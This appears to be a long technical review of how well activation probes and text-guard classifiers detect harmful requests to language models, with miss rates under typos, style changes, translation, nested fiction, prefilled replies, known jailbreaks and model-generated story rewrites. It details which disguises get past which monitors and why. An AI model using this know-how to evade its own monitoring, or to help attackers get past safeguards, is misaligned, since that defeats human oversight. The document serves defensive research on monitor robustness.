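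AUROC can mislead in this way even when nobody rewords the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for high-stakes conversations that combined activations with features of the text. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the high-stakes conversations at a threshold chosen to keep false positives below 5%. This was partly because the threshold was stricter than necessary, flagging only 0.7% of the other conversations. In a test of whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases, although the AUROC was calculated on individual attempts and each case covered up to ten. Gao also found a training method that lowered another probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms.

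The 12-point loss from typing errors probably overstates what an attacker would gain against a deployed monitor. David and colleagues added errors to the harmless messages too, and measured recall at the threshold that flagged 1% of those altered messages. Errors raised the scores of some harmless messages, by 0.185 or more for the top 5%, so this threshold was probably higher than the one for clean text. A deployed monitor would keep its clean-text threshold, so it would probably miss fewer of the attacker's messages, but it would flag more honest users who type carelessly.

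The 97.4% starting point also overstates how well the probe does on unfamiliar data. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, its average recall was only 38.9% on clean text and 35.4% with typing errors, so unfamiliar data lowered recall far more than typos did. The further drop from typos was small partly because the probe caught almost nothing in some datasets even without them. On the two datasets where it did best, typos lowered recall by 8 and 11 points, close to the original drop.

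### Reading one token or many

A probe that reads many tokens is partly protected against an error at one of them. If a probe averages its scores over 100 tokens and a typo lowers one token's score by 3, the average falls by only 0.03.

David and colleagues compared five designs on the small set of errors near the end of the message and on a deliberately extreme test with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in recall at 1% false positives, in percentage points. The neural network in the third row is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token before the averaging.

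| Probe | A few errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Learned weights (attention), all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling nearly eliminated the loss from errors near the end. A neural network that read only the last token still lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so using a more complex classifier did not help.

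The spread-out errors affected every design. When half the tokens change, the effect on an average depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. In the 100-token example, fifty changes of −3 would lower the average by 1.5, but if about half of them were +3, they would mostly cancel out. David and colleagues leave open whether typos tend to shift activations in the same direction.

They attribute the neural network's 17-point loss to its even averaging, which can't give the corrupted tokens less weight. That doesn't seem to fully explain the loss, because the linear probe on the last 16 tokens also averaged evenly and lost only 4.5 points. The network may have exaggerated the effect of misspelled tokens before averaging them, or averaging over a longer stretch of text may have mattered. The comparison didn't include a linear probe averaged over the whole message, which would help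 separate these explanations.

The results for spread-out errors don't show which of the other pooled designs is best either. Attention and maximum pooling did slightly better than the 16-token average, but their losses varied by more than a point between test runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Did the requests keep their intent?

These losses would mean little if the typos had made the requests unintelligible. To check, David and colleagues had all three models answer 100 prompts, half of them harmful, with and without each kind of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the answers and judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs.

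For harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the probe tests, the figure was 98% under both kinds of error. If the probe's test messages were similar, lost intent can't account for falls in recall of 12 and 17 points.

The answers changed more often. Claude judged the two answers equivalent, both in content and in whether the model complied, in only 76.6% of pairs. Most of the differences came from typos in every second word. The model's decision on whether to refuse changed in 27 of the 294 harmful pairs, 15 times towards helping and 12 times towards refusing. An attacker who gets past the probe with typos would therefore still face most of the refusals that the correctly typed request would have met.

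### From typos to paraphrase

David and colleagues did not test paraphrases. A paraphrase changes most of the tokens, so there may be no unaltered text before the readout in which the effect can fade. Typos in every second word, which hurt every design, are similar in this way. But unlike typos, a paraphrase uses correctly spelled words in a normal order, and a model that combines them into the same meaning might produce similar activations.

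Models give a sentence and its paraphrase similar activations to some extent. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, by checking whether the two sets of activations had the same nearest neighbours. The similarity was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again in the last. A probe halfway through the model, such as the one Kramár and colleagues use, therefore has a better chance of withstanding paraphrase than the last-layer probe in the typo tests. It could still fail, because two activations can have the same neighbours and fall on opposite sides of a probe's threshold.

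Acevedo and colleagues also found that phrasing and meaning are only partly separate in the activations. When they removed the component shared by sentences with the same grammatical pattern, the similarity between sentences with the same meaning fell. A developer who deleted that component to make a probe ignore phrasing could therefore lose some of the meaning too.

A model's activations for equivalent texts can differ a lot even in the layers where they are most alike. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between activations for the same fact in English and another language peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers of two older models, LLaMA2 and BLOOM. A similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37°, or a shift of 6.3 if R = 10. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, about a third of this shift would have to point against w to cause a miss.

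Two studies tested probes on reworded text and got very different results, though both probes were for truthfulness, not harm. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction for honesty that worked almost perfectly on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, barely better than guessing. Swapping individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as restructuring the sentences or translating them into another language and back, so the loss didn't simply grow with the amount of rewording. The direction probably depended on something specific to the original questions that even light rewording removed.

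*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is more encouraging. Its probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.998 on its training examples and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The paper treats the difference as a modest effect of rewording, but the questions changed as well. On new questions with the original wording, its probes for the same model scored about 0.92, so the rewording itself may have had almost no effect. However, the rewording only put a stock phrase in front of the answer. It left the final words unchanged, and the probe read the last token.

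Both studies, like the derivation above, kept the probe fixed and changed the text. Retraining the probe on altered text doesn't necessarily restore its accuracy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on statements with typos, noisy punctuation, unusual word order or translation. These probes still separated true statements from false ones less well than probes trained and tested on the originals, because the edits had made the information harder to extract from the activations. The effect may be smaller for harmful requests, since judging whether a statement is true requires the model to recall a fact, while a request's purpose is usually apparent from the text. Haller and colleagues considered more natural rewording, but they note that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that differ enough from the original and still reliably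 keep its meaning.

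## Fixed rewrites: style, translation, fictional framing and prefilled replies

The simplest attacker chooses one way of rewriting requests, such as translating them into Swahili, and applies it to every request without testing it against the monitor. Tests of these fixed rewrites show what a monitor misses when the attacker isn't targeting its weak points. An attacker who can find those weak points should do at least as well.

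### Answers in a different style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes that detect lying in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. Kumar trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of answers apart using the last token's activation. On held-out answers, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

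Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, collected 200 honest and 200 dishonest answers in each, and ran the same probes on them. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added style | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
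| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of the eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the 27B model, every style reduced the probe's performance to roughly chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more fully, which moves their activations further from the ones the probe was trained on. That explanation fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but it fits the 1B model less well, because Kumar describes that model as poor at following style instructions, yet its probe did worse than the 4B model's on five of the eight styles.

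The collapse also depends on the layer. The 27B probe in the table read layer 27 of 62. In a later experiment, Kumar trained a probe on layer 34 using only plain answers, and it had AUROCs of 0.79 to 1.00 on the same eight styles, with a mean of 0.92. On robotic answers, AUROC rose from 0.43 to 0.998. A developer with only plain answers would have had no reason to prefer layer 34, since every layer past the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on them. Kumar chose it while training probes on several styles at once, and that training recovers most of the loss. The fall to chance therefore occurred in one probe at one layer, and the 27B model's activations still contained most of the information.

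These probes may not have been detecting lies. When told to lie, the models still included the correct answer in 29% to 41% of their responses. At the two model sizes Kumar checked, the probes distinguished these failed lies from honest answers as well as they distinguished real lies. They had apparently learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie. In the style tests, the style instruction came directly after the instruction to lie, so it changed both the wording of the answer and the text that the probe's signal probably came from. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

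Kumar's result is suggestive but indirect evidence about harmful requests. Kumar told the models to lie, and the style varied in their replies while the wording of the questions stayed the same. A user who writes in slang or verse might therefore have a much smaller effect. In Devbunova's test, which was closer to that case, a formal tone barely changed the probe's classifications. Kumar's result matters more for monitors that read the model's reply, because a user can ask for a reply in any style.

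### A probe and two text guards

Aremu and colleagues mainly study a monitor with a secret key, but they also tested an ordinary probe on rewritten harmful requests. They changed the harmful questions in XSTest in four ways, without consulting a monitor. They translated the questions into nine languages (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), put them inside a story within a story (nested fiction), and applied a set of codes and altered spellings. They also used an automated search that kept rewriting the text in front of a request until the model complied.

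They sent the results to Qwen2.5-7B and kept the cases where a GPT model judged the reply harmful. They had trained the probe on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges. For comparison, they ran two text guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, on the replies. The miss rates below are for thresholds that flag 1% of harmless messages.

| Change to the request | Missed by probe | Missed by Llama Guard 3 | Missed by Qwen3Guard | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | AUROC, Qwen3Guard |
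|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 62% | 66% | 39% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Nested fiction | 86% | 85% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Codes and altered spelling | 33% | 64% | 61% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Automated search | 75% | 90% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The probe had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, on all four kinds of rewrite. At the strict threshold, however, its miss rate on translated attacks was 23 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard's, and it missed more nested-fiction attacks than either guard model did.

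The probe caught 38% of the translated attacks, and those outscored at least 99% of harmless messages. If the AUROC of 0.95 was measured on the same harmless messages, the other 62% outscored about 92% of them on average, because 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.92 ≈ 0.95. To catch a typical missed attack, the provider would have to flag about 8% of harmless messages, 80 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for most of their thresholds.

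By the same calculation, however, the translated attacks that Llama Guard missed scored higher than only about 15% of harmless messages. It rated them as safer than most harmless text, so no usable threshold would catch them. Qwen3Guard also reads text and did best on translation, so reading text is not a disadvantage in itself.

Nested fiction got past all three monitors at least 77% of the time. This may be because the reply is itself a story, much of it dialogue and scenery. Another possible reason is that the help in such a story may be vaguer, in which case a monitor would be right to give it a lower score. Aremu and colleagues had a GPT model judge whether each reply gave real assistance, but didn't grade how much.

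It is also unclear how much of the lost recall came from the rewriting, because the comparison has no miss rate for the same questions in plain English. The dataset also changed from BeaverTails to XSTest, and such a change can lower recall a lot by itself. A plain-English baseline would be hard to get in this design, since the model probably refuses most of the plain questions and the evaluation counts only successful attacks.

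These miss rates are much higher than an earlier result would suggest. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that probes usually caught ordinary jailbreaks, with recall of 90% or more at a 1% false positive rate. Both studies counted only successful attacks, so that rule can't explain the gap, but the training data may. The 2024 probes' harmless training examples came from everyday chat and from XSTest's innocent questions, which use alarming words in harmless contexts. Most of those probes also combined several layers, and they ran on a different model, Llama-3-8B. The two studies' attacks overlapped only partly.

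The threshold may matter as much as any of these, because the threshold that gives 1% false positives depends on which harmless messages the researchers use. In an extreme example, *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set a probe's threshold on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. On a Llama model, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Letting nearly all of those through would require a far higher threshold, and the probe would then miss many more harmful requests. Two papers' figures for recall at 1% false positives may therefore not be comparable.

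### English-trained probes in other languages

The 62% for translation is an average over nine languages as different as Italian and Javanese. Balani and Panda (2026) give results for each language in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on the last token's activation for English prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then tested the probes on machine translations into nine languages. They used two sets of prompts. The easy set combined harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard set was XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble its harmful ones.

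| Language | Easy set, Qwen | Hard set, Qwen | Hard set, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
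| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Translation barely changed the AUROC on the easy set. On the hard set, the probes still did well in widely used languages but lost much of their accuracy in Telugu and Swahili, and performed close to chance in Amharic.

Bad translations could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but the gap between the easy and hard sets on Qwen was 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This makes translation quality an unlikely explanation for Telugu, though the same program translated in both directions and may have undone some of its own mistakes. The way models split text into tokens could also explain the pattern. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English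 word, and about one in Mandarin. But it also uses about five in Hindi, where the probe did fairly well, and nine languages are too few to settle the question.

The foreign prompts were translations of the prompts that the probes had trained on, which gave the probes an advantage. The 0.993 for French therefore doesn't show that the probe would do as well on new French requests. The low scores for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic are more striking because the probes had the same advantage there.

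Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) are more optimistic in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten widely used languages and tested it in 23 languages on three models. Most AUROCs were above 0.85, including many in cases where the model rarely refused.

However, scores in the less common languages were lower overall, so a threshold set on the major languages could be too high for them. Suppose harmful requests score about 4 in English, harmless ones score about 0, and the threshold is 3. If every score drops by 2 in Amharic, harmful requests still outscore harmless ones by 4, and the AUROC doesn't change. But a typical harmful request now scores 2, and the monitor misses it. A shift like this could also explain some of the translated attacks that Aremu and colleagues' probe missed,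 if its threshold came from English text.

A badly placed threshold is easier to fix than missing information. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each class in the target language often improved classification. On Gemma-2-9B, calibrating a slightly larger classifier in one uncommon language worked about as well for the other uncommon languages. On Llama-3.1-8B it often didn't, so a developer couldn't rely on the classifier in a language without examples from it.

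Balani and Panda object that Aziz and colleagues used only easy harmless prompts, which also came from Alpaca. This is a fair objection to claims about what the model represents. But most harmless messages in ordinary traffic are easy, and the hard ones matter to a monitor mainly because they can cause false alarms. The two papers agree that harmful requests in uncommon languages usually stand out from plainly harmless ones. Neither paper reports recall at 1% false positives, so neither shows how many translated attacks a monitor would miss.

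A probe trained in the target language does not have to transfer from another language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained separate probes for 18 languages on pairs of prompts that differed only in the harmful phrase. In the 13 languages with the most training data, the AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. Performance dropped mostly in the other five, and in Yoruba and Zulu the probes fell close to chance in the late layers.

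Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction that indicates harm in English and the one that indicates it in each other language. It was 40° to 65° for the best-resourced languages and nearly 90° for the least-resourced. If harm moved an activation in a direction 65° from an English probe's weights, the probe's score would change only 42% as much as if the activation moved the same distance along the weights. At 85°, it would change only 9% as much.

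The problem is probably smaller than these angles suggest. They are measured between the weights of fitted probes, and with 770 prompts per language and more than 3,500 dimensions, many different sets of weights fit the examples about equally well. The French and Spanish results above would also be hard to explain if the mismatch were serious.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic measurements in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They had native speakers correct translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they computed the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how much of the English difference it retained along the English direction. Of the twelve combinations of language and model in their main comparison, only Swahili on Llama retained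 more than 10%, at 27%.

Even if the average difference shrinks to a tenth, harmful prompts can still outscore nearly all harmless ones if the scores within each group also lie close together. But in six of the twelve combinations the difference was slightly negative, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Two of these were Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5, where Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance. They built their direction from ten languages, not just English, and the two papers used different prompts. Either could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has yet tested them separately.

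Oppong and colleagues also had the native speakers adapt each translated question to local idiom and circumstances while keeping its intent. This changed the retained share by about three percentage points at most, so nearly all of the loss had come from the change of language.

Translation also weakens the model's own refusals. Aziz and colleagues found that their three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the major languages but only 43.9% in the six least common. The answers may not be useful to an attacker, however. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B got 26.2% right, when guessing gives 25%. If a model barely understands a request, a probe can hardly detect the request's purpose, but the model can't help the attacker much either. The more dangerous case is a language that the model understands well but that is missing from the probe's training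 data. All of these studies used models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they can't show how common that case is in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Prefilled replies

A prefilled opening, as *INSEP* (2026) describes it, makes the model continue from a state in which it appears to have already agreed.

A prefilled opening comes after the user's message, and each activation depends only on the text up to its position, so prefilling doesn't change the activations inside the message. A probe that reads only the message therefore gives the same score either way, which means prefilling can't hide a request from it and it can't detect that prefilling was used.

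Prefilling helps the attacker by making the model refuse less often. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 harmful requests and the probe misses 100 of them. If the model refuses 95 of those 100, five attacks succeed. If prefilling cuts the refusals to 40, then 60 succeed. The attacker's success rate rises from 0.5% to 6%, but a developer who tracked only the probe's miss rate wouldn't notice, because it stays at 10%.

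Some probes read the last token before the model starts to write. If an attacker has prefilled part of the reply, that token may be the end of the prefilled text, and its activation reflects an apparent agreement to help as well as the request. A probe trained only on ordinary requests has had no examples of this combination, so its score could move in either direction.

A probe that reads the reply has more evidence to use. The attacker controls the opening words, but the model writes the rest, and its activations while giving harmful help should differ from those during a refusal or a harmless answer. But the model has to produce some harmful text before the probe can react, so the provider must either briefly delay the text or stop the answer partway through.

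If most of the harmful replies in its training data begin with eager agreement, such a probe could also learn to detect the eagerness rather than the harm, and would then miss harmful replies that open differently. Training models to refuse after a prefilled opening carries a similar risk. *INSEP* addresses it by training with 86 openings in many tones and formats and testing with different ones.

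There is little sound evidence on how well either kind of probe handles prefilling. Mitra (2026) tried to measure this in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but according to a notice added to the paper in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including those on prefilling. A better test would run the same harmful requests with and without a prefilled opening, and would include harmless prefilled requests. Developers often use prefilling for innocent reasons, such as making a model answer in a fixed format, and if the test left out harmless prefilled requests, a probe could get a perfect score by flagging every prefilled reply.

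## Rewrites by a language model against production-grade probes

Most of the results so far come from simple linear probes on small open models. Kramár and colleagues tested more elaborate probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and had a language model reword each request separately to disguise it, instead of applying one fixed change to all of them. The probe they selected for further study missed 8.6% of harmful requests in their original wording and 42.5% of the rewritten ones.

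These figures describe probes that the researchers built for the study, which may differ from the ones Google runs in Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind helped build the production safeguards and published some of what it learned in this study. They say that adding probes to production is complex because it involves many parts of Google's systems.

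### Training, testing and the price of a false alarm

The study covers one kind of misuse, help with cyberattacks. This misuse is hard for any monitor to detect because a request to break into a system can closely resemble a request to protect one, and both resemble everyday programming questions.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, mostly short attack requests that security experts had labelled and ordinary messages unrelated to attacks. The training data included no rewrites, known jailbreaks or very long prompts.

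The test data also deliberately differed from the training data, because a test set drawn at random from the same source can hide a probe's reliance on shortcuts. The real user traffic in the training set came from one Google product. The ordinary messages used to set thresholds came from elsewhere and excluded programming, while those in the final test were all about programming.

They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points. They then kept the run and threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, which is data set aside for such choices. Their published totals match this formula:

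weighted error = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57

F is the average false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, H is the average false-positive rate on harmless security questions, and M is the average miss rate. In the final test, rewrites are one of five kinds of attack covered by M, so their miss rate has a weight of 1/57 in the weighted error. If the selected probe had caught every rewrite, its weighted error would have fallen only from 2.6% to 1.9%.

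The validation set contained no rewrites, so rewrites didn't influence the threshold or the choice of training run. That is a sensible priority for a company with a lot of harmless traffic, but these designs might do better than 42.5% against rewrites if a developer tuned them for that purpose.

### Averages, maximums and rolling windows

The designs differ mainly in how they pool tokens. Most first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector, yⱼ. The probe then uses learned vectors v and q to compute two numbers for each token. The value, sⱼ = v·yⱼ, measures how harmful the token looks, and the weight, aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ), determines how much that value counts in an average.

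Attention pooling takes the weighted average over the whole message:

score = Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Maximum pooling, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, uses only the highest value:

score = maxⱼ sⱼ

Rolling-mean pooling takes the weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

score = maxₜ (Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at token t

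The selected probe uses rolling-mean pooling. It does this ten times in parallel with different learned vectors and adds up the results.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose harmful tokens have a value of 5 and a weight of 150, ordinary tokens have a value of −1 and a weight of 1, and the probe flags any score above 0. The last column shows a harmless message in which one stray token has a value of 5 but a weight of only 1.

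| Pooling | 10 harmful tokens in a row among 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in a row among 1,000,000 | 1 stray token among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 2.6 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling mean | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

The plain mean misses the harmful passage in both the shorter and the longer message. Attention detects it in the shorter message, but a million ordinary tokens outweigh it in the longer one. The maximum detects it at any length but also flags the harmless message. Only the rolling mean classifies all three messages correctly, though a stray token with a high weight could make it misclassify a message too.

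The results on very long prompts follow this pattern. When the researchers hid attack requests among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them, the attention probe missed 88%, and the selected probe missed 3%.

### Making the rewrites and checking that they were still harmful

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack request as a new story in which the attack fit naturally. This is a form of fictional framing.

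Kramár and colleagues call this "adaptive red teaming", although Gemini wrote each final rewrite in a single attempt. They first tried an iterative attacker that received feedback after each attempt on whether it had got past the monitor and whether a judge had rated the reply harmful. In a trial on 100 requests, repeating the first attempt the same number of times worked slightly better, so they dropped the iteration.

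The researchers used the monitor's verdicts to improve the instructions given to the rewriting model, but did not adjust individual rewrites to the monitor. They improved the instructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program or prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The share of attempts that got past the monitor and drew a harmful reply rose from 20% to 26%. The rewrites are therefore probably somewhat better at evasion than those of an attacker with no access to any monitor.

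The researchers used the automated judge described earlier to exclude rewrites that had lost their harmful intent. The judge compares each reply with an unprotected model's answer to the original request. Suppose Gemini turned a request for working malware into a scene in which a character talks about malware. The unprotected model would answer the original request with code, but the reply to the rewrite would contain only dialogue, so the judge would reject the rewrite.

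Judging the reply is a stricter test than judging the reworded request, because a request reworded as a story can keep its criminal theme but elicit nothing that would help a criminal. However, judging the reply makes the results depend heavily on the judge.

### What the monitors missed

The final test had 431 rewrites, plus 17,108 prompts that the researchers made by applying publicly known jailbreaks to the attack requests. The table shows results for seven probes and two text guards, which are Gemini models instructed to classify the text. The first three columns of figures are miss rates and the last three are false-positive rates.

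| Monitor | Original requests | Rewrites | Known jailbreaks | Ordinary short messages | Ordinary long messages | Harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (rolling mean) | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Rolling-mean training, maximum in use | 8.1% | 23.0% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.8% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 27.6% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
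| Attention | 10.0% | 43.4% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 17.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 14.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Linear, plain mean | 13.7% | 47.6% | 70.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text guard | 8.6% | 20.7% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as text guard | 16.0% | 33.9% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

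Rewriting roughly doubled the miss rates of the text guards but multiplied the selected probe's miss rate by five. The probe reads Flash's activations, yet it missed 183 of the 431 rewrites, while Flash missed only 89 when prompted directly. Flash therefore caught at least 94 rewrites that the probe missed. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller models.

The activations may still have contained the necessary information. The second probe in the table uses the same layer, training data and training method as the selected one and differs only in its final pooling step. It missed 23.0% of the rewrites, about the same as Flash. It flagged nearly twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe, but fewer than Flash.

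Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than Flash but also flagged fewer harmless messages, so it may have applied a stricter standard for calling a message an attack rather than being worse at judging harm. This kind of text guard answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both the misses and the false alarms.

### Why known jailbreaks are a poor guide

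The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.5%. On rewrites, they missed 42.5% and 47.6% respectively, so the improved pooling barely helped there.

The likely reason is that many known jailbreaks leave the request intact and add text around it. Text added after a request, such as a prefilled reply, doesn't change the request's own activations. It can lower an average over all tokens, but not the maximum or, if the request is at least ten tokens long, the highest rolling mean. Added text can therefore only raise the score of a probe that uses either of those two measures, which may be why the selected probe caught known jailbreaks more often than the bare requests.

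This protection doesn't hold against text placed before the request, which can change the activations of later tokens. It also fails when the attacker replaces the request. If a story expresses the attack in different words, there may be no stretch of ten tokens that resembles the attacks in the training data.

A developer who tested only on known jailbreaks could choose the wrong probe. An early AlphaEvolve design did far worse than the selected probe on known jailbreaks, missing 42.3% of them, but much better on the rewrites, missing 28.1%.

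Standard classification tests would have been even less useful. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs on public datasets covering subjects such as ethics and news, using the open model Gemma-2-9B, with training and test examples from the same source. Every design with attention or AlphaEvolve pooling had a median AUROC between 0.970 and 0.983.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The probe with the lowest miss rate on rewrites, 3.9%, would be unusable because it flagged 44% of ordinary long messages and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The long messages average more than 900,000 tokens, and with maximum pooling any single token can trigger an alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, the probe would flag 59% of 900,000-token messages.

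This probe missed 3.9% of the rewrites and 8.4% of the original requests. A disguise is unlikely to make harm easier to recognise, so the lower miss rate may not reflect an ability to recognise disguised attacks. More likely, the rewrites are longer, which gives the maximum score more chances to cross the threshold, or the probe reacts to something in the style of the stories.

Some of the differences between probes in the rewrites column may arise because some probes are more likely to flag long or dramatic text in general. The researchers could have tested this by having Gemini turn harmless security questions into similar stories and counting how many each probe flagged.

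The linear probe with a moving average has a similar problem. It keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value it reaches. It missed only 14.2% of rewrites, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long messages and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

A lower miss rate on rewrites doesn't always come with more false alarms. AlphaEvolve's final design, found by searching about 2,500 candidates, missed 27.6% of rewrites. It flagged fewer ordinary short messages and harmless security questions than the selected probe, but slightly more long messages. Its main weakness was on known jailbreaks and attacks spread over several turns. The version of the selected design with maximum pooling also didn't flag more ordinary short messages than the selected probe, but Kramár and colleagues didn't choose it because its overall results varied much more between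 training runs.

For any one design, however, setting the threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1 in their formula, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. They report results for both weights. With a weight of 1, the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short messages, compared with 0.7% with a weight of 5, but it missed 16.7% of the original requests and 69.6% of the rewrites.

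A false-positive rate of 0.2% is closer to what companies accept on live traffic, so 69.6% may be the more realistic miss rate for a probe that acts alone. Flash flagged about the same share of ordinary short messages and missed 20.7% of rewrites. But it also flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 2% for the probe at this setting, so the comparison still isn't quite fair to the probe. Google's researchers also tested the probe in a cascade with a text guard.

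### Chance, labels and the judge

With 431 rewrites, the margin from sampling error alone is about 5 points either way for the selected probe's 42.5% and about 4 for Flash's 20.7%. The gap is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test requests.

Differences between training runs are harder to assess, because Kramár and colleagues give error bars for the overall score but not for rewrites. A version of the selected design with twice as many parallel parts missed 50.6% of the rewrites. On the overall score, the selected design beat AlphaEvolve's in only 51% of simulated repetitions of the training and selection process, so the study doesn't establish which of the best designs is better. The error bars for probes show how much the score might change with another 100 training runs, while those for text guards show how much it might change with another test set.

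The researchers suspect that some of their labels are wrong. If a harmless request is labeled "attack", a monitor that correctly lets it pass is recorded as missing an attack. Such errors could account for part of the 8.6% miss rate on original requests, but they're unlikely to explain the rise to 42.5% on the rewrites, because the rewrites started from the same collection of requests and then had to pass the check on the reply.

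The judge that performed this check is a more serious concern. If it mistook harmless replies for harmful ones, the test set would contain harmless rewrites, and letting them pass would again count as a miss.

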